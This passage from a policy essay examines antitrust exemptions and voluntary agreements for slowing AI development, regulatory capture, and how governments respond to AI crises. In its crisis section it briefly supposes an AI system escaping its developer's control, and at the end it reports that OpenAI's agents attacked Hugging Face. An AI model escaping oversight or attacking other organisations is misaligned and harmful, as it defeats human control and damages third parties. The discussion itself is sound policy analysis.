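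Y2K is a poor precedent for an agreement to slow AI development. Firms that cooperated on Y2K did more work than they would have done alone, and their customers got working products sooner. AI developers that agreed to slow down would supply less, or supply it later. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has cited the airlines as a precedent for safety cooperation, which also differs from an agreement to slow down. Airlines and manufacturers agreed on which warning devices to fit, whereas the equivalent of slowing AI development would be Boeing and Airbus jointly postponing their next aircraft.

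Congress was also able to write the 1998 law for a single event. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats is a closer model for a danger with no end date, but its repeated lapses show that a temporary exemption is awkward when the danger is permanent.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks in July 2026, goes further than the 1998 law in some ways and is stricter in others. It covers risks such as foreign theft of models, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over critical infrastructure (U.S. Senate, 2026). Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). Price-fixing and boycotts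 would stay illegal. According to PolicyRisk, the antitrust exemption would extend to "limited delays or restrictions", and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*). The bill might therefore allow a short joint delay for a specific danger, but not a general slowdown.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in late November, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption.

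Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when an AI model reaches a defined level of danger. No exemption would then be needed, because companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. A legal requirement is also the model's remedy when a firm would lose market position by holding back.

### The case for cooperation

Supporters' first argument for cooperative programmes is speed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that safe harbours would let industry deal with risks before they cause harm, and Felstead saw no sign in June that a law on pausing was coming soon. But a promise made quickly can still take a long time to have any effect. Although the heads of four companies endorsed slower development within a day, a pledge to slow down still needs a trigger, an inspector and a condition for starting again.

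Private companies also control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues note in recommending better channels for sharing it with governments. A government that depends on a company's data may be badly placed to contradict the company. Officials can reduce that dependence by hiring their own testers, as Britain and the United States have done, although the testers still need access to the company's model.

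A small group of developers can easily meet and agree on safety, but it can also easily agree to exclude others. Koskinen needed more than 25 working groups, whereas the leading American AI developers can meet as a single group. But Anthropic says that a useful pause would need laboratories in several countries, and the Chinese ones were not invited. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the American proposal a "club" whose founders had written the rules before choosing the guests.

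### The case against it

That last worry is regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also fear the exemption would strengthen the largest ones.

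A rule can favour large developers without anyone intending it. If a required set of tests costs $10 million, it adds 0.1 percent to the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 10 percent to the budget of a developer that spends $100 million. The large developer might welcome the rule for that reason, and might also be right that the tests are necessary.

The evidence of capture is so far mostly circumstantial. Meta's chief executive drafted the White House Accord that his company signed, but Ferguson's hostility to an exemption suggests that at least one regulator is not serving the companies' interests. Governments can also guard against capture. Britain's Y2K assessors had to meet a common benchmark and publish their results, and a government could let small developers and outside researchers help set such a benchmark. An expert quoted by the Chamber of Commerce went further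 and concluded that developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives and that binding regulation in advance would be the best policy.

Voluntary programmes may also delay such rules. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the world waits for voluntary restraint, AI governance will arrive "too late – if at all". The best answer is that until recently there was little law to delay. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to impose a duty of care on AI developers and have government auditors test their products, but Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) said the measure was unlikely to become law because Trump seemed unwilling to sign it.

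That answer has weakened since the November elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting an AI bill to require audits where AI systems help to build their successors, and more reporting of safety incidents. Trump can still veto the bill, but the threat of regulation has probably grown, which gives developers more reason to offer a demanding voluntary agreement and more to gain if the offer persuades Congress to wait.

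The government's other interests are harder to guard against. Four developers of frontier models won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026, during a dispute over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon left the company out of further agreements, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. A company that sees this may hesitate to refuse a large customer on safety grounds. The government also promotes the industry. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned. Nvidia is one of the companies that promised the White House they would control their own AI risks.

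A government can also set conditions as a customer. The bill described by The Vanguard USA would make large AI suppliers report their security measures to the Pentagon and notify it of acute national security risks within 72 hours. Koskinen's council could not use contracts this way with most of the firms it was trying to persuade. The bill has not passed, and its conditions would mainly protect military interests, which are not always the same as the public's.

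### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that persuasion or better summits can produce binding international rules for AI while the United States and China compete for advantage. They expect that rapid progress may become possible only after a serious AI failure, and compare three past crises to see what helped. They think the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act. Covid-19 did far more harm but led to few lasting international arrangements, because countries disputed its origin, distrusted experts and blamed one another.

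By these standards, a large attack through insecure software would be the most likely to get a competent response. Its cause would be fairly clear, and several countries already have agencies that deal with such attacks. In Britain, WannaCry led to a more centralised response to cyber attacks. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would be more likely to resemble Covid-19, because governments might argue about whether the system, its developer or a foreign attacker was responsible, and no international body would have the authority to decide.

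The study therefore recommends that governments prepare before a crisis by drafting treaty texts, agreeing on what they consider intolerable, and giving their AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies. Voluntary testing could help, since an institute that has examined models for years will be more useful when one fails.

Three crises chosen for their variety are a small basis for a general rule, and Y2K is a counterexample to part of that rule. Governments and firms in many countries repaired systems before anything had gone badly wrong. They did so without a treaty, and they all faced the same fixed deadline.

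Four months after the study appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The direct harm fell mainly on one company, and by the end of September the American government had responded only with a voluntary accord. Based on the study, one would expect this response to a failure that did not hurt the major powers equally, but an administration opposed to new rules might have responded the same way to a larger failure.
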